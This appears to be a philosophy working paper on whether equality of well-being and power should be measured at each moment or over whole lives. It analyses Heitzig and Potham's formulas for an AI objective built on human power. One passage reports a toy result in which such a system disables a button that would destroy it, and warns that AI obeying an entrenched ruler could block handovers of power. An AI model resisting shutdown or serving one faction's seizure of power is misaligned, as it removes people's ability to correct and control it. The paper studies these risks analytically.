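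However, comparing people moment by moment makes equality very sensitive to timing, which McKerlie himself saw as a fundamental problem. Suppose two patients need similar operations, and each drops from 3 units to 1 for a week. If they have surgery in the same week, they are equal throughout. If they have it in different weeks, there is a gap of 2 units between them in both weeks. Equality at every moment therefore gives the hospital a reason to schedule them together, although this would help neither patient. Priority and sufficiency avoid the problem because they count a week at 1 unit the same whether or not somebody else is having a bad week too.

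Moment-by-moment views still imply that a single moment of agony matters in an otherwise wonderful life. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, who also wants people to have enough throughout their lives, does not think this requires meeting their basic needs every second. Davies accepts the implication, because it would be odd to say there was no reason to prevent a moment of agony if we could foresee and prevent it. The reason may be weak, but a year of agony contains many more such moments. Strict lifetime equality also has trivial implications, such as concern about one sad moment in one of two very happy lives.

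This objection may apply less to power than to pain, because Heitzig and Potham's measure also counts goals that people could reach later. A sailor on a submarine has very few options for three months but can plan what to do on returning home, so the measure falls by less than a count of immediate options would. The measure can also be calculated for any moment, whereas it is harder to say how much of a good like knowledge or achievement belongs to a particular day. However, the discount for waiting partly brings back the choice of how long a period to compare, since a steeper discount lowers the sailor's measured power further.

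### Making every life worse

Philosophers have long objected that equality can favour "levelling down", which means making better-off people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a government takes 3 units from whichever caste is on top, so that A has 1 and then 0, and B has 0 and then 1. Inequality at each time falls, with the sum of the gaps dropping from 8 to 2. But each person's lifetime total also falls from 4 to 1, and nobody is better off at any time (own calculation). Valuing equality at each time therefore gives a reason to make everyone's life worse, whereas valuing lifetime equality gives none here because the lives were already equal.

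Lifetime equality has the same problem in other cases. Davies points out that it gives a reason to harm Bilal, since his total is higher than Adali's. Temkin would say that harming him is better in one respect, but that other moral principles forbid it. Kappel describes a weaker form of egalitarianism, on which the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality. Defenders of the simultaneous segments view can give either answer.

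McKerlie uses levelling down to test whether people value equality at a given time or priority for the worse off. He asks whether anyone would lower the better off, to no one's benefit, to remove a gap at a particular moment. He also applies the test inside one life. Nobody would make a woman's happy thirties worse just to match her unhappy fifties. Helping her in her fifties first, even if it somewhat lowers her lifetime total, seems more reasonable. He concludes that priority, but not equality, can apply between the parts of a life.

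Under priority at each time, pure waste never counts as an improvement, because any loss of well-being lowers the score. But a change that gives everybody a smaller lifetime total can count as one. For example, each person's total is 4 when the castes swap and 3 under steady equality at 1.5 units. The square roots sum to 4 for the swapping castes and 4.9 for steady equality, so steady equality ranks higher (own calculation).

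McKerlie replies that a prudent person does not always want the largest total. Such a person, he says, should care equally about every part of their life and give extra weight to the parts that go badly. If that is right, a life with 1.5 and then 1.5 can be better than one with 4 and then 0, and no one has lost out. If prudence does require the largest total, the objection stands, and everyone has reason to complain about a principle adopted on their behalf.

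### Past deprivation

Suppose that after the first twenty years of the caste society, A has had 4 units and B has had 0. The government can now either swap the castes or give both people 2 units. Swapping would leave each with 4 over their whole lives, while sharing would leave A with 6 and B with 2. The simultaneous segments view favours sharing, because swapping would add another gap of 4. B could fairly reply that A has already had twenty good years at B's expense.

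B's deprivation still matters on this view. The first twenty years will always count as bad, but nothing that happens later can reduce the total, so past inequality gives no reason to compensate anyone. Kappel adds that we can still act now to prevent inequality we foresee. Davies likewise holds that people have a claim to have a shortfall below the threshold ended or avoided, but not to be compensated for every moment they spent there.

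An even more forward-looking view would give priority to whoever will be worst off from now on. Kappel thinks it might be hard to turn into policy, since it would keep giving people new aims. The simultaneous segments view has the same aim at every date, even if no later action can change the part of the sum that lies in the past. (A later section deals with what ignoring the past does to an AI system's plans.)

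The past also includes people's choices, so a view that ignored it entirely might reward the brother who spent his inheritance. McKerlie thinks that a supporter of simultaneous segments can still accept inequalities that people freely chose, even if they now regret the choice. This is harder to say on the priority view, because on that view someone in misery is just as badly off if the misery is their own fault, and relieving it is worth just as much. He suggests that responsibility might instead weaken other people's reasons to help.

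The most common reply is to keep a lifetime principle as well. B then has a claim based on the lost twenty years, which has to be weighed against the reasons for equality now. Davies rejects giving one principle absolute precedence or using one only to break ties, because either would make one of the principles almost irrelevant. Davies suggests dividing a health budget between the two kinds of claim instead of weighing them for each patient. This avoids some hard decisions about individual patients, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the budget.

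### How far the dispute rests on intuitions

Almost every step in this debate relies on people's judgments about examples. Lippert-Rasmussen, whose later work supports comparing lifetimes, asks advocates of the momentary view for an example in which nothing else could explain the judgment. He notes that McKerlie says the old people in the unequal city lack dignity and compares their treatment to racial injustice, so readers may be reacting to disrespect. Davies replies that this standard is too high. The story of Adali and Bilal has no such cues, since the reader learns only that Bilal's future will be very bad. But his case supports a reason to help people who are badly off, not equality at each time.

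The examples also fit more than one principle. McKerlie admits that judgements which seem to support priority at particular times could be reinterpreted as support for equality, and that someone might hold both views. Cases of levelling down distinguish the two principles, but only by appeal to another intuition. Someone who sincerely thinks it good, in one respect, to take 3 units from the ruling caste has not made a logical mistake. The objection about segment length depends least on intuitions, because a measure whose results change with the length of the segments is incomplete however anyone feels about the cases.

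It is uncertain how well these intuitions carry over from well-being to power, because Temkin's beggar and Bilal are both suffering. McKerlie asks whether a person in intense pain has a claim because they are badly off overall at that time or because of the pain itself. If it is because they are badly off overall, they should have priority for any improvement in their life, and he is not sure people would agree. Pain relief and a wider choice of futures are different kinds of help. A better test for power would be someone who is comfortable but lacks options, such as a woman who had plenty of choices when she was younger and now lives in a pleasant care home where staff decide everything for her. If she has a claim to more say over her life now, it cannot come from suffering or from an unequal lifetime share.

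## Whether later power makes up for earlier powerlessness

A farmer can save money from a good year to live through a bad one, but the woman in the care home can't save the choices she had at forty. She may still benefit from some of them, but none lets her decide when to get up tomorrow. Power also raises problems that income and well-being do not. It is often power over somebody else, and the person who holds it may refuse to hand it on. And because power concerns what someone could do in the future, it is easy to count the same opportunity more than once.

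### Living under someone else's control

Relational egalitarians judge equality by how people treat one another, not by how much each person has, and they object to domination, exclusion and stigma. Bidadanure argues in *Justice Across Ages* (2021) that this focus on treatment affects which stretch of time matters. In Cass's summary, the usual reasons for comparing whole lives, responsibility and compensation, do not apply to domination. If caste B spends twenty years under caste A's orders and the two then swap places, nothing B later does to A changes how A treated B.

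Cass rejects adding up domination by giving each person a point for every year as master, because relational egalitarians do not think that ruling over others makes a life go better. If A and B each rule for forty years, they end up with forty points each but never relate as equals, which is what relational egalitarians want. In both halves, whoever serves may also lose self-respect, and whoever rules may become arrogant.

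This argument shows that being a master does not make up for having been a servant, but B still gains freedom from A's orders in the second half. A defender of the complete-lives order could therefore leave out mastery and count only years of freedom, and A and B would have forty each.

Heitzig and Potham's measure counts A's 4 bits the same whether they come from a good education or from B's obedience. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not investigate people's ability to influence the power of others.

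The measure also treats unused control as harmless. In political philosophy, "republican" theories of freedom hold that a servant is unfree if a master could interfere at will, even if the master never does. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, rejects this view and equates freedom with ability. Heitzig and Potham's measure fits Schmidt's view, since it estimates a person's chance of success from how others are likely to behave. Suppose a servant can ask for any one of sixteen things. If the master always agrees, the servant has 4 bits, as much as a free person with the same sixteen options. If the master refuses one request in five, the servant has log₂(16 × 0.8²), or about 3.4 bits (own calculation).

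On the republican view, both servants lack freedom, and no way of adding up their bits of power over time would show this. Likewise, if the care home staff would agree to anything the woman asked for, her measured power might be high, but she would still have to ask. Anyone who thinks this matters needs a separate rule about control, whichever order the AI system uses to combine people and times.

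### Ruling and being ruled in turn

There is an old argument that taking turns in power is a form of equality. In the *Politics*, Aristotle counts ruling and being ruled in turn as one part of freedom in a democracy. Athenians could serve on the city's council for a year at a time, and no more than twice in a lifetime. Magistrates had to account for their conduct when they left office.

Lippert-Rasmussen defends a modern version, which Cass quotes. In his example, one person serves the other for forty years, then they change places, and both know from the start that this will happen. He thinks they can relate as equals over their whole lives, even though at any given time one of them is the master.

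Cass agrees that knowing about the switch makes a difference. A master who will later be the servant has a reason not to abuse the position, and the servant need not feel inferior, because the roles don't reflect anything permanent about either person. Cass credits Lippert-Rasmussen with a test case in which both people forget their past roles every time they switch and do not know that another switch is coming. Their relationship seems worse than that of two people who know about the switches, although they spend the same number of years in each role.

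Still, the master might be allowed to decide where the servant goes and whom the servant sees. Cass holds that this is domination even if fear of the future keeps the master from using this power. In a milder example, two flatmates agree that one will do all the housework for a year and the other will do it the next, because this is more efficient than sharing it. Neither can interfere with the other's basic liberties, and both agreed to the plan. In any one year, one flatmate serves the other, but over time they are equals.

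Cass therefore divides relational equality into two parts. The first is that nobody should dominate or stigmatise anyone else at any time. The second is that, if this condition holds, some differences of power can be acceptable when seen over a longer period. Children, for example, can expect to have the same rights as their parents one day, so ordinary parental authority does not mark them as inferior. But the prospect of growing up did not make it acceptable for ancient Roman law to let a father kill his children.

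Athenian council members were more like the flatmates than the castes, because their terms were short and the other citizens kept their rights. In the running example, B has 0 bits in the first period, which is the kind of turn that Cass's condition rules out. If A had 4 bits and B had 2, B could still choose among four outcomes, and taking turns would be easier to defend. But the number of bits alone can't show whether a turn meets Cass's condition, which concerns what A is allowed to do to B.

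### Whether the switch happens

Taking turns in power can be equal only if the second turn comes. Aristotle complained that men of his day wanted to stay in office permanently because of what they could gain from it. A fair division of money can be secured by paying B now, but when A and B take turns in power, B has only a promise during A's turn, and A is often the person best placed to break it.

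Political parties sometimes sign agreements to rotate the top office, and Colombia's National Front is a well-known example. The Liberal and Conservative parties had fought a long and bloody civil conflict and then lived under a military ruler. From 1958 to 1974 they alternated the presidency every four years and divided public posts equally. The agreement held for all four terms, partly because the two parties shut everyone else out. In 1970, when it was the Conservatives' turn, their candidate narrowly beat the former military ruler, whose supporters alleged fraud. The M-19 guerrilla movement took its name from the date of that election, 19 April.

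Israeli politicians have agreed several times to take turns as prime minister. Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Shamir made such a deal in 1984 and swapped on schedule in 1986. In 2020, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz agreed that Netanyahu would serve first and Gantz would take over in November 2021. The government failed to pass a budget, parliament dissolved in December 2020, and Gantz never became prime minister. In 2021, Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid agreed to swap in August 2023. Their coalition collapsed in 2022, and Lapid took over more than a year early, but only as a caretaker for six months, until a new government took office. In Ireland, Micheál Martin handed over to Leo Varadkar in December 2022, as their parties had agreed in 2020.

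A few well-known cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. The politicians in these cases also all kept a party, a seat in parliament and the protection of the courts while they waited. A caste with none of these would find it much harder to enforce its turn.

This risk lowers the value of taking turns. Suppose that A has 4 bits in the first period and B has 0, and that they switch in the second with probability p. If they switch, each has a total of 4 bits, which scores 4 under the plain complete-lives rule. If they don't, A has 8 and B has 0, which scores 0. Taking turns therefore scores 4p on average. If both instead had 1.5 bits in each period, the score would be 3, so taking turns is better only if the chance of a switch is above 75 per cent (own calculation).

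Long turns make this harder. If there is a 3 per cent risk each year that A will cancel the arrangement, the chance that it survives twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. Taking turns is then worth about 2.2, less than steady equality. If a turn lasts five years, the chance is about 86 per cent and the value is 3.4 (own calculation).

The time-slice order does not account for this risk, because it is the same whether or not one person is on top in both periods. Heitzig and Potham build the same insensitivity into their combined figure for any moment, which depends only on how many people have each level of power. An AI system that relied on this figure alone would have no reason to object on the day that A refused to step down.

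It would have some reason to object earlier, though, because individual power includes goals that a person could reach later. Suppose that B will be able to choose among sixteen outcomes after the switch, one of which is B's present situation, and that the wait reduces the value of a future outcome by 10 per cent. If the switch is certain, B's power during the first period is log₂(1 + 15 × 0.9²), or about 3.7 bits. If the chance of a switch is one half, it is about 2 bits, and if the chance is one in ten, it is less than 0.2 bits (own calculation). If A decided to cancel the switch, B's power would therefore fall immediately, even if the switch was years away.

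In the running example, 0 bits is appropriate if B has no real prospect of a turn, or if B's goals cannot wait. A relational egalitarian will find 3.7 bits hard to accept, since it implies that B is nearly A's equal during the years when A controls B.

AI could make promises to switch less reliable. A ruler who refuses to leave office has usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did this work and obeyed whoever was in charge, fewer people could refuse. A system that resists being shut down would add to the problem. In a toy model with one human, Heitzig and Potham find that their own system would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently end its help. That may be reassuring if the system serves everybody, but less so if A has taken control of it.

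The same paper also suggests how an AI system could protect a switch. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain conditions, a system that can make binding commitments does at least as well by committing at the outset to the plan it would have followed anyway, because the person then knows what the system will do and can plan around it. If a system irrevocably committed to working for B from a fixed date, B would have more power even before that date. However, the proof assumes a single, perfectly rational human, so it does not cover an A who would lose from the commitment and tries to prevent it.

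### Counting the same option every year

Adding up power over a life can also count the same choice twice. If B is certain of a turn, B has 3.7 bits in the first period and 4 in the second, for a total of 7.7. A has 4 bits and then 0, for a total of 4. Each chooses once among sixteen outcomes, but B's total is almost double A's because it includes B's turn both in advance and when it arrives (own calculation).

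In *Distributing freedom over whole lives* (2011), the political philosopher Ian Carter explains why this happens with freedom and not with goods like welfare. Any statement about freedom involves both the time when a person is free and the time of the action they are free to perform. If someone locks Carter's study door for two hours, he is not free now to leave in one hour, but he is free now to leave in three. Freedom over a whole life could therefore be summed over actions or over the moments at which the person is free to perform them.

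For example, a housing office might tell a tenant that she can move once, to either of two flats, at any time in the next ten years. This gives her 1 bit of power each year until she moves. Her total for the decade is 1 bit if she moves in the first year and 10 bits if she waits until the tenth, although she makes the same single choice. The table compares three ways of counting her power, which correspond to conceptions that Carter distinguishes. It ignores the discount for waiting (own calculation).

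| What the tenant may choose | Range of outcomes at the start | Sum of each year's power, including later options | Sum of each year's power, counting only that year's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two flats at any time, and she moves in year 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of two flats at any time, and she moves in year 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One of two flats, but only in year 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| A new two-way choice every year | 10 | 55 | 10 |

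In the last row, every combination of ten choices counts as a different outcome, so there are 1,024 possible outcomes at the start, or 10 bits. This falls by one bit each year, and the yearly values add up to 55.

Counting only the actions available within each year removes the repetition when the tenant has to wait, but not when she could move at any time. Carter also finds this method implausible, since how free someone is today surely depends on what they will be able to do next year, unless their life is about to end.

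The repeated counting may be partly justified, because a tenant who waits ten years can change her mind every year, and that flexibility may be worth something in itself. But it can hardly be worth as much as ten separate choices. An AI system that added up power in this way would also have a reason to discourage people from making lasting decisions, because marrying, emigrating or having a child closes off other options from then on.

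Heitzig and Potham notice a version of this incentive. Obeying an irreversible order removes the person's ability to change course, so a delay "leaves h with decision power for longer", where h is the human. They reply that the system will eventually obey, because otherwise the person would have no power at all to achieve what they ordered.

The paper's worked example gives a system a different reason to delay, which is to protect the person from their own mistakes. The person chooses between two actions and makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and the system counts only the person's power at that moment. The system does best to ask for confirmation once. By the paper's formula, the discounted chance of getting the intended result is about 0.89 without confirmation, 0.96 with one request and slightly under 0.96 with two (own calculation). A system that also counted power in later periods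 would have a further reason to wait, even if the person never made mistakes.

### Starting options and fresh starts

Carter's first method, which he calls the "starting-gate" conception, avoids repeated counting (second column of the table). At the start of life, a person has a branching tree of possible lives, and the amount of freedom in the whole life is the amount in that tree. The method gives plausible results for A and B. At the start of the first period, A has 4 bits and B has 3.7 if the switch is certain. If the chance of a switch is one in ten, B has less than 0.2. The method takes account of whether B can rely on the promise, but it overlooks what A does to B in the meantime.

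This view is much harsher towards people who make bad decisions. The brother who spent his inheritance had the same options at twenty as the brother who saved, so on this view he has no claim at fifty. Carter discusses the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who faced this problem when arguing for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone for life. A single large payment at the start of adulthood would offer all the same freedoms, since people could invest it and live on the proceeds. It would also offer some extra ones, such as buying a sports car, but some people would then be destitute in old age. Van Parijs preferred regular payments out of mild paternalism, to protect older people from the weak will of their younger selves. Carter objects that this fits badly with the reason for caring about freedom, which is respect for people as makers of their own plans.

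In *Freedom with forgiveness*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2005) offers another reason to help. He argues that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom, so people who come to think they mismanaged their share should get a fresh start, even if careful savers have to pay for it through taxes. One worry is that people will spend freely and pretend to be sorry later. Fleurbaey finds that a forgiving policy still differs significantly from an unforgiving one when people can misrepresent what they want. The best policy in his analysis also puts protective limits on what people can do early in life.

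Fleurbaey's idea fits power better than money in one respect. An unforgiving policy limits people's later options because of what they wanted when they were younger, but the reason to measure power by the goals people can attain is that their wants change. A person who had sixteen options at twenty and none at fifty can no longer act on anything they learned in between.

In a later article (2018), Carter argues against part of this view. He concludes that people's liability for the costs of their past choices does not fade over time, but that a society may limit the choices they can make early on. Carter and Fleurbaey therefore agree on early limits but disagree about forgiveness. Such limits can reduce power only slightly, as measured in bits. If a young person has four possible plans and the law forbids the one that would leave no options in old age, their starting power falls from 2 bits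 to about 1.6 (own calculation).

Carter's earlier proposal combines the two ways of counting. Society should first aim for the greatest equal freedom at the start of life, and then guarantee everybody a minimum of freedom at every later time. The minimum has to include what people could do in the rest of their lives. It might be provided as one payment at the beginning of adulthood and another at retirement. Carter bases the proposal on Parfit's account of personal identity.

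A minimum of this kind would help B, who did not choose to be powerless in the first period. It would have to apply during that period, though, because a payment at forty cannot restore the options B lacked at twenty-five.

Those years may also reduce what B can do later. Carter points out in the 2018 article that people who fail to make plans lose some of their capacity to plan as well as some of their opportunities. He cites John Stuart Mill's remark that mental and moral powers improve only with use. The same is probably true of people who were never allowed to make plans. If B takes over with the same sixteen options that A had but, for lack of practice, gets the intended one only 70 per cent of the time, B has log₂(16 × 0.7²), or about 3 bits, where A had 4 (own calculation). The second turn would have to be longer than the first for the totals to match.

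## The two orders written as objectives for an AI system

An AI system meant to protect B's second turn, or to judge how far that turn makes up for the first, needs a formula that combines people and times. Heitzig and Potham (2026) build one in five steps, from a single goal to everything that might happen to everyone. The table gives the steps in the time-slice order.

| Quantity | What the step combines | Formula |
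|---|---|---|
| C, goal attainment | Chance and delay, for one person and one goal | 1 if the goal already holds, otherwise γ_h × the average C one step later |
| I, individual power | All of one person's possible goals | log₂ of the sum of C^ζ |
| P, present aggregate power | All people at one moment | −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) |
| T, trajectory value | All moments in one course of events | −log₂ of the sum of γ_r^k × 2^(−ηP), where k counts the steps from now |
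| L, long-term value | All courses of events that might follow | −log₂ of the average of 2^(−ρT) |

The designer chooses the values of the Greek letters. The discount factors γ_h and γ_r lie between 0 and 1. The others control how heavily the formula penalises unreliable options (ζ), inequality between people (ξ), inequality between times (η) and uncertainty about the future (ρ).

### One person's power

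If γ_h is 0.9, a goal that someone will certainly reach in three steps has a C of 0.9³, or 0.73. If the world reaches an end state before the person reaches the goal, C is 0. The averages take into account what the AI system will do, so its plans affect the power it is measuring. Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms for C leave open several ways of weighing chance and delay, and they choose the simplest.

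Setting the exponent ζ to 2 gives the squaring in the earlier coin-toss example. They favour 2 partly for its symmetry. Someone who can guarantee any one of k outcomes has log₂(k) bits, while someone who gets one of them at random, whatever they do, has −log₂(k) bits.

A person's power can be negative only if none of the goals on their list already holds. In the 2026 version, every possible state of the world must satisfy at least one goal on each person's list. At least one goal therefore already holds and counts as 1, so I ≥ 0.

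### Everyone's power at one moment

The next step relies mainly on a requirement about delay. If everything takes one step longer, every C shrinks by the same factor, so after taking the logarithm everyone loses the same number of bits (about 0.3 if γ_h is 0.9 and ζ is 2). Heitzig and Potham require that such a delay never change which of two situations is better. They also require that people whose power is the same in both situations have no influence on the ranking. Given a few more technical conditions, the ranking must then follow either a plain sum of bits or one of two exponential formulas. Of these, only the formula in the table is averse to inequality.

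A lower sum inside the logarithm means a higher P. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 0.5, and a person with 2 bits adds 0.25. If A has 1 bit and B has 2, the sum is 0.75 and P is about 0.4 bits. This is less than either of them has, so P is not an average. As ξ rises, the least powerful person accounts for a growing share of the sum, and the ranking approaches one based only on that person's power.

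In 2025, Heitzig and Potham illustrated ξ = 1 by counting options. If someone with many options loses one, the system can make up for it by giving two more to another person with the same number, or five more to a person with twice as many. For example, five extra options for someone with 40 just outweigh the loss of one by someone with 20 (own calculation: 1/19 − 1/20 ≈ 0.0026, and 1/40 − 1/45 ≈ 0.0028).

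The value of ξ also determines how well a person's last bit is protected. With ξ = 1, as in the 2025 paper, one other person's gains cannot make up for losing it. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who have 1 bit each cannot make up for the loss. That is three people if ξ = 2 and seven if ξ = 3.

They concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that individuals have some minimal rights. The protection weakens as the number of people grows, however. Suppose three people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, so the cost is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3, the cost falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33 (own calculation).

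### Momentism

The fourth step combines the moments. Its first axiom, which Heitzig and Potham call "momentism", requires the value of a course of events to depend only on the sequence of P figures, one for each moment.

Suppose that in each of two periods A has 3 bits and B has 1. With ξ = 1, P is about 0.68 in each period. If A and B swap places in the second period, P does not change in either period. T depends only on the two values of P, so the swap leaves T unchanged for any η and any discount factor.

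Heitzig and Potham describe their axioms for time as mostly standard, with two exceptions. Momentism isn't one of the exceptions, and it may be standard in economics, but Nagel and other defenders of comparing whole lives reject it. They could instead start from an axiom that makes each person's lifetime figure depend only on that person's own sequence of I, and the overall value depend only on the lifetime figures. The 2026 paper doesn't develop axioms for this alternative. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham adopted the time-slice form, a discounted sum of rewards for each moment, without an axiom and gave tractability as the reason.

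Two further axioms produce the discount factor γ_r. The first is that adding the same opening period to two futures doesn't change which is better. The second is that it is better to have the higher of two P figures earlier. With γ_r at 0.99, a moment a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the present. The second axiom is controversial. Heitzig and Potham cite a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, who thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments.

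The setting η raises each moment's penalty to a power before the formula adds the penalties up. Any η above 0 makes the formula averse to an uneven sequence of P, but that does not guarantee the preference Heitzig and Potham wanted in 2025, for two people alternating between 1 and 2 bits over both rising together from 1 to 2. With ξ = 1, the penalty before applying η is 0.75 in each period for alternating, and 1 and then 0.5 for rising together. Without discounting, both futures total 1.5 when η is 1. When η is 2, alternating totals 1.13 and rising together totals 1.25. When η is 0.5, the totals are 1.73 and 1.71, so the formula prefers rising together (own calculation). The 2026 axioms therefore allow settings that reverse the preference.

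### Uncertainty and the choice of action

T assigns a value to one course of events, but an action can lead to many. An action that leads to a T of either 2 or 4 bits with equal probability is as good as a certain 2.7 bits when ρ is 1, and a certain 2.5 bits when ρ is 2 (own calculation). Heitzig and Potham want the system to reduce uncertainty, so they require ρ to be positive.

Setting ρ to 1 also makes the calculation much easier, because the long-term cost of a situation is then the cost of the present moment plus γ_r times the average long-term cost of the situations that could come next. A program can therefore work backwards from the end, one step at a time.

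The system chooses each action with a probability that rises as the action's expected cost falls, and a further setting, β_r, controls how sharply. This is meant to limit the damage if the measure misses something important about power. With the settings in the 2025 paper, η = 1.1 and β_r = 5, this randomness nearly cancels the preference for alternating. The cost is 1.457 for alternating between 1 and 2 bits and 1.467 for rising together, so a system choosing between the two futures in a single step would pick the alternating one only about 51% of the time (own calculation).

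### Combining each life first

For the complete-lives order, Heitzig and Potham apply the same operations in a different sequence. The system first calculates a value L_h for each person's life. It raises 2^(−I) to the power η at each moment, adds up the moments with a discount factor, averages over possible futures and takes −log₂ of the result. It then combines people by taking −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξL_h), which gives the overall value L′. The discount factor can differ from person to person to reflect life expectancy. Although L_h is called "individual lifetime power", it counts power only from the present moment on.

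This reversal also changes when the system averages over possible futures. In the time-slice formula, it does so last, after comparing people. In L′ it averages before comparing them, so it compares people's prospects rather than the lives they will actually lead.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether A or B has 4 bits in both periods, while the other has 0. With ξ = 2, η = 1, ρ = 1 and no discounting, the complete-lives cost before the toss is 2.26, because A and B have the same prospects. Taking turns has the same cost. If everyone knows in advance that A will dominate, the cost is 4.02 (own calculation).

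Few people who care about whole lives would consider a lottery for lifelong dominance as good as taking turns. The cost given by the formula also jumps from 2.26 to 4.02 as soon as the coin lands. Both problems disappear if the system calculates the cost of each possible future by comparing the whole lives in it, then averages over the futures. The comparison of the two orders is therefore clearest without uncertainty.

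### When the two formulas agree

Let x = 2^(−I), which is 1 for a person with 0 bits and halves with every extra bit. Suppose there is no uncertainty, ρ is 1, and everyone has the same discount factor. The formulas omit the discount weights, which multiply each period in the same way in both.

At any moment, 2^(−P) is the sum of x^ξ over people, so 2^(−ηP) is that sum raised to the power η. Adding up the moments gives the time-slice cost:

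sum over times of (sum over people of x^ξ)^η

In the other order, 2^(−L_h) is the sum of x^η over one person's moments. Raising it to the power ξ and adding up the people gives the complete-lives cost:

sum over people of (sum over times of x^η)^ξ

If ξ and η are both 1, both formulas sum x over every person and every time, so the order of addition doesn't matter. With discounting, both are the same weighted sum.

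At equal settings, the two formulas always rank futures alike only when ξ and η are both 1. If A and B exchange their levels of power in a single period, the time-slice cost stays the same. The complete-lives cost generally changes unless ξ is 1, because any other exponent makes it matter whether two bad periods fall to the same person. With ξ at 1, if two futures differ only in one period, the time-slice formula ranks them by the sum of x in that period, and the complete-lives formula by the sum of x^η. These rankings always agree only if η is also 1.

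The two orders can also agree when their formulas use different parameter values. The time-slice formula with ξ = 2 and η = 1 sums x² over every person and time, as does the complete-lives formula with ξ = 1 and η = 2.

ξ and η mean different things in the two formulas. With only one person, the time-slice formula ranks futures by the sum of x^(ξη), while the complete-lives formula ranks them by the sum of x^η. A designer might want an exponent of 2 when comparing people at one moment and 1 when comparing the moments of one life. That requires ξ = 2 and η = 0.5 in the time-slice formula, but ξ = 2 and η = 1 in the complete-lives formula. A comparison that uses the same ξ and η in both formulas may therefore change how the system treats a single person as well as the order of combination.

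### Separability

Agreement between the formulas is a special case of a general theorem. A ranking of tables is separable by people if, when two tables differ only in one person's row, the other rows don't affect which table is better. It is separable by times if the same holds for columns.

The theorem applies when there are at least two people and two periods, every combination of power levels is possible, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and a table gets better whenever one cell improves and the rest stay the same. If such a ranking is separable both by people and by times, we can give each cell a number that rises with the power in it, so that the better table always has the larger total. The numbers need not be bits, and they may depend on the period as well as on the level of power.

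The economist Gérard Debreu proved the underlying result in 1959 for the case where every group of cells is separable, and Heitzig and Potham use it in their own proofs. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that when two separable groups overlap, the groups made by joining them or taking one from the other are separable too. A row and a column always share a cell, so separable rows and columns are enough to make every group separable. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato (2015) proved a version for tables in which some combinations may be impossible. The philosopher John Broome arranges people and times in the same kind of grid in *Weighing Lives* (2004), a book about how to value lives of different lengths and populations of different sizes.

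The time-slice formula is always separable by times, but it is separable by people only if η is 1. Suppose ξ is 1 and η is 2. A will have 1 bit in one period and 2 in the other, while B has 0 bits and then 4. The cost is 1.88 if A has 2 bits first and 2.35 if A has 1 bit first. If B instead has 4 bits and then 0, the two costs swap (own calculation). The best time to help A therefore depends on how much power B has in each period.

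The complete-lives formula is always separable by people, but by times only if ξ is 1. Suppose A had 4 bits in the first period and B had 0, and the system can give one of them 2 bits in the second period and the other 1. With ξ = 2 and η = 1, the loss is 1.88 if B gets the 2 bits and 2.35 if A does, so the system should favour B. If B had been ahead in the first period, it should favour A (own calculation).

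Kappel's priority view, with its sum of square roots, is separable by times and by people, which is why it gave the swapping castes and the fixed castes the same score. An AI system's objective has to give up separability by times to tell them apart. Leaving discounting aside, it has to give up separability by people to prefer alternating to rising and falling together. Neither seems a great loss, since it is hard to see why an AI system deciding whom to help next should have to ignore either who is badly off at the same time or who was badly off before.

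Some combinations of power levels may be impossible. Someone who is certain to have many options tomorrow can't have 0 bits of power today unless the discount for waiting is total. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem for their own axioms by applying them to every possible model of the world.

### Four reasons for time slices

Heitzig and Potham give four pragmatic reasons for the time-slice order. The first is that P measures everyone's power at present, which lets people reason about the balance between generations or between humanity and AI. This is a good reason to calculate P, but a system with L′ as its objective could also calculate and report P.

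The second reason is that existing reinforcement learning methods can look for a good policy under the moment-by-moment cost. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, and the negative of each moment's cost can serve as the reward. If ξ is not 1, the complete-lives cost does not split into separate amounts for each moment, so these methods do not apply to it directly.

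This is the strongest of the four, but it is weaker than it looks. When ρ is 1, each person's lifetime cost is still their present cost plus their discounted future cost. In the small worlds that Heitzig and Potham analyse, which have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one, a program could work backwards and store one extra number per person for each state. It already has to store a C for every person and every goal.

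The time-slice reward isn't an ordinary reward either, because people's power depends on the system's own policy, so the reward changes as the system learns. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham say that the part of their learning method that trains the policy might not converge for this reason. The larger obstacle for L′ may be inconsistency. As the coin toss shows, a plan that looks good beforehand can look bad later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

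The third reason is that P and L together exactly define the limit on a system that assists someone. The system may take an action only if the expected long-term cost afterwards is no higher than if aggregate power stayed at its present level for ever. With P = 1, η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, the cost per moment is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/0.01 = 50 (own calculation).

A designer can set a similar limit in the complete-lives order by calculating the cost of everyone keeping their present power and using that as the ceiling. The lifetime figures would also allow a separate limit for each person, which P does not. Under the aggregate limit, the system could still leave one person with nothing if enough others gained. Separate limits would prevent this, but they might also forbid almost everything, since most useful actions take an option away from somebody.

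Heitzig and Potham's last reason is the practice of applied economists, and they cite Ramsey on saving and William Nordhaus on climate change. These economists' work gives little support to this particular formula. Ramsey considers the consumption of a whole community over time, and Nordhaus's climate model uses average consumption in each period, so neither has separate people to compare. Both then add up the periods, and if each person's well-being enters a plain sum, the result is the same in either order. Raising each moment's total to a power before adding makes the order matter, and the practice of these economists does not show that a system should do this.

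### Experiments

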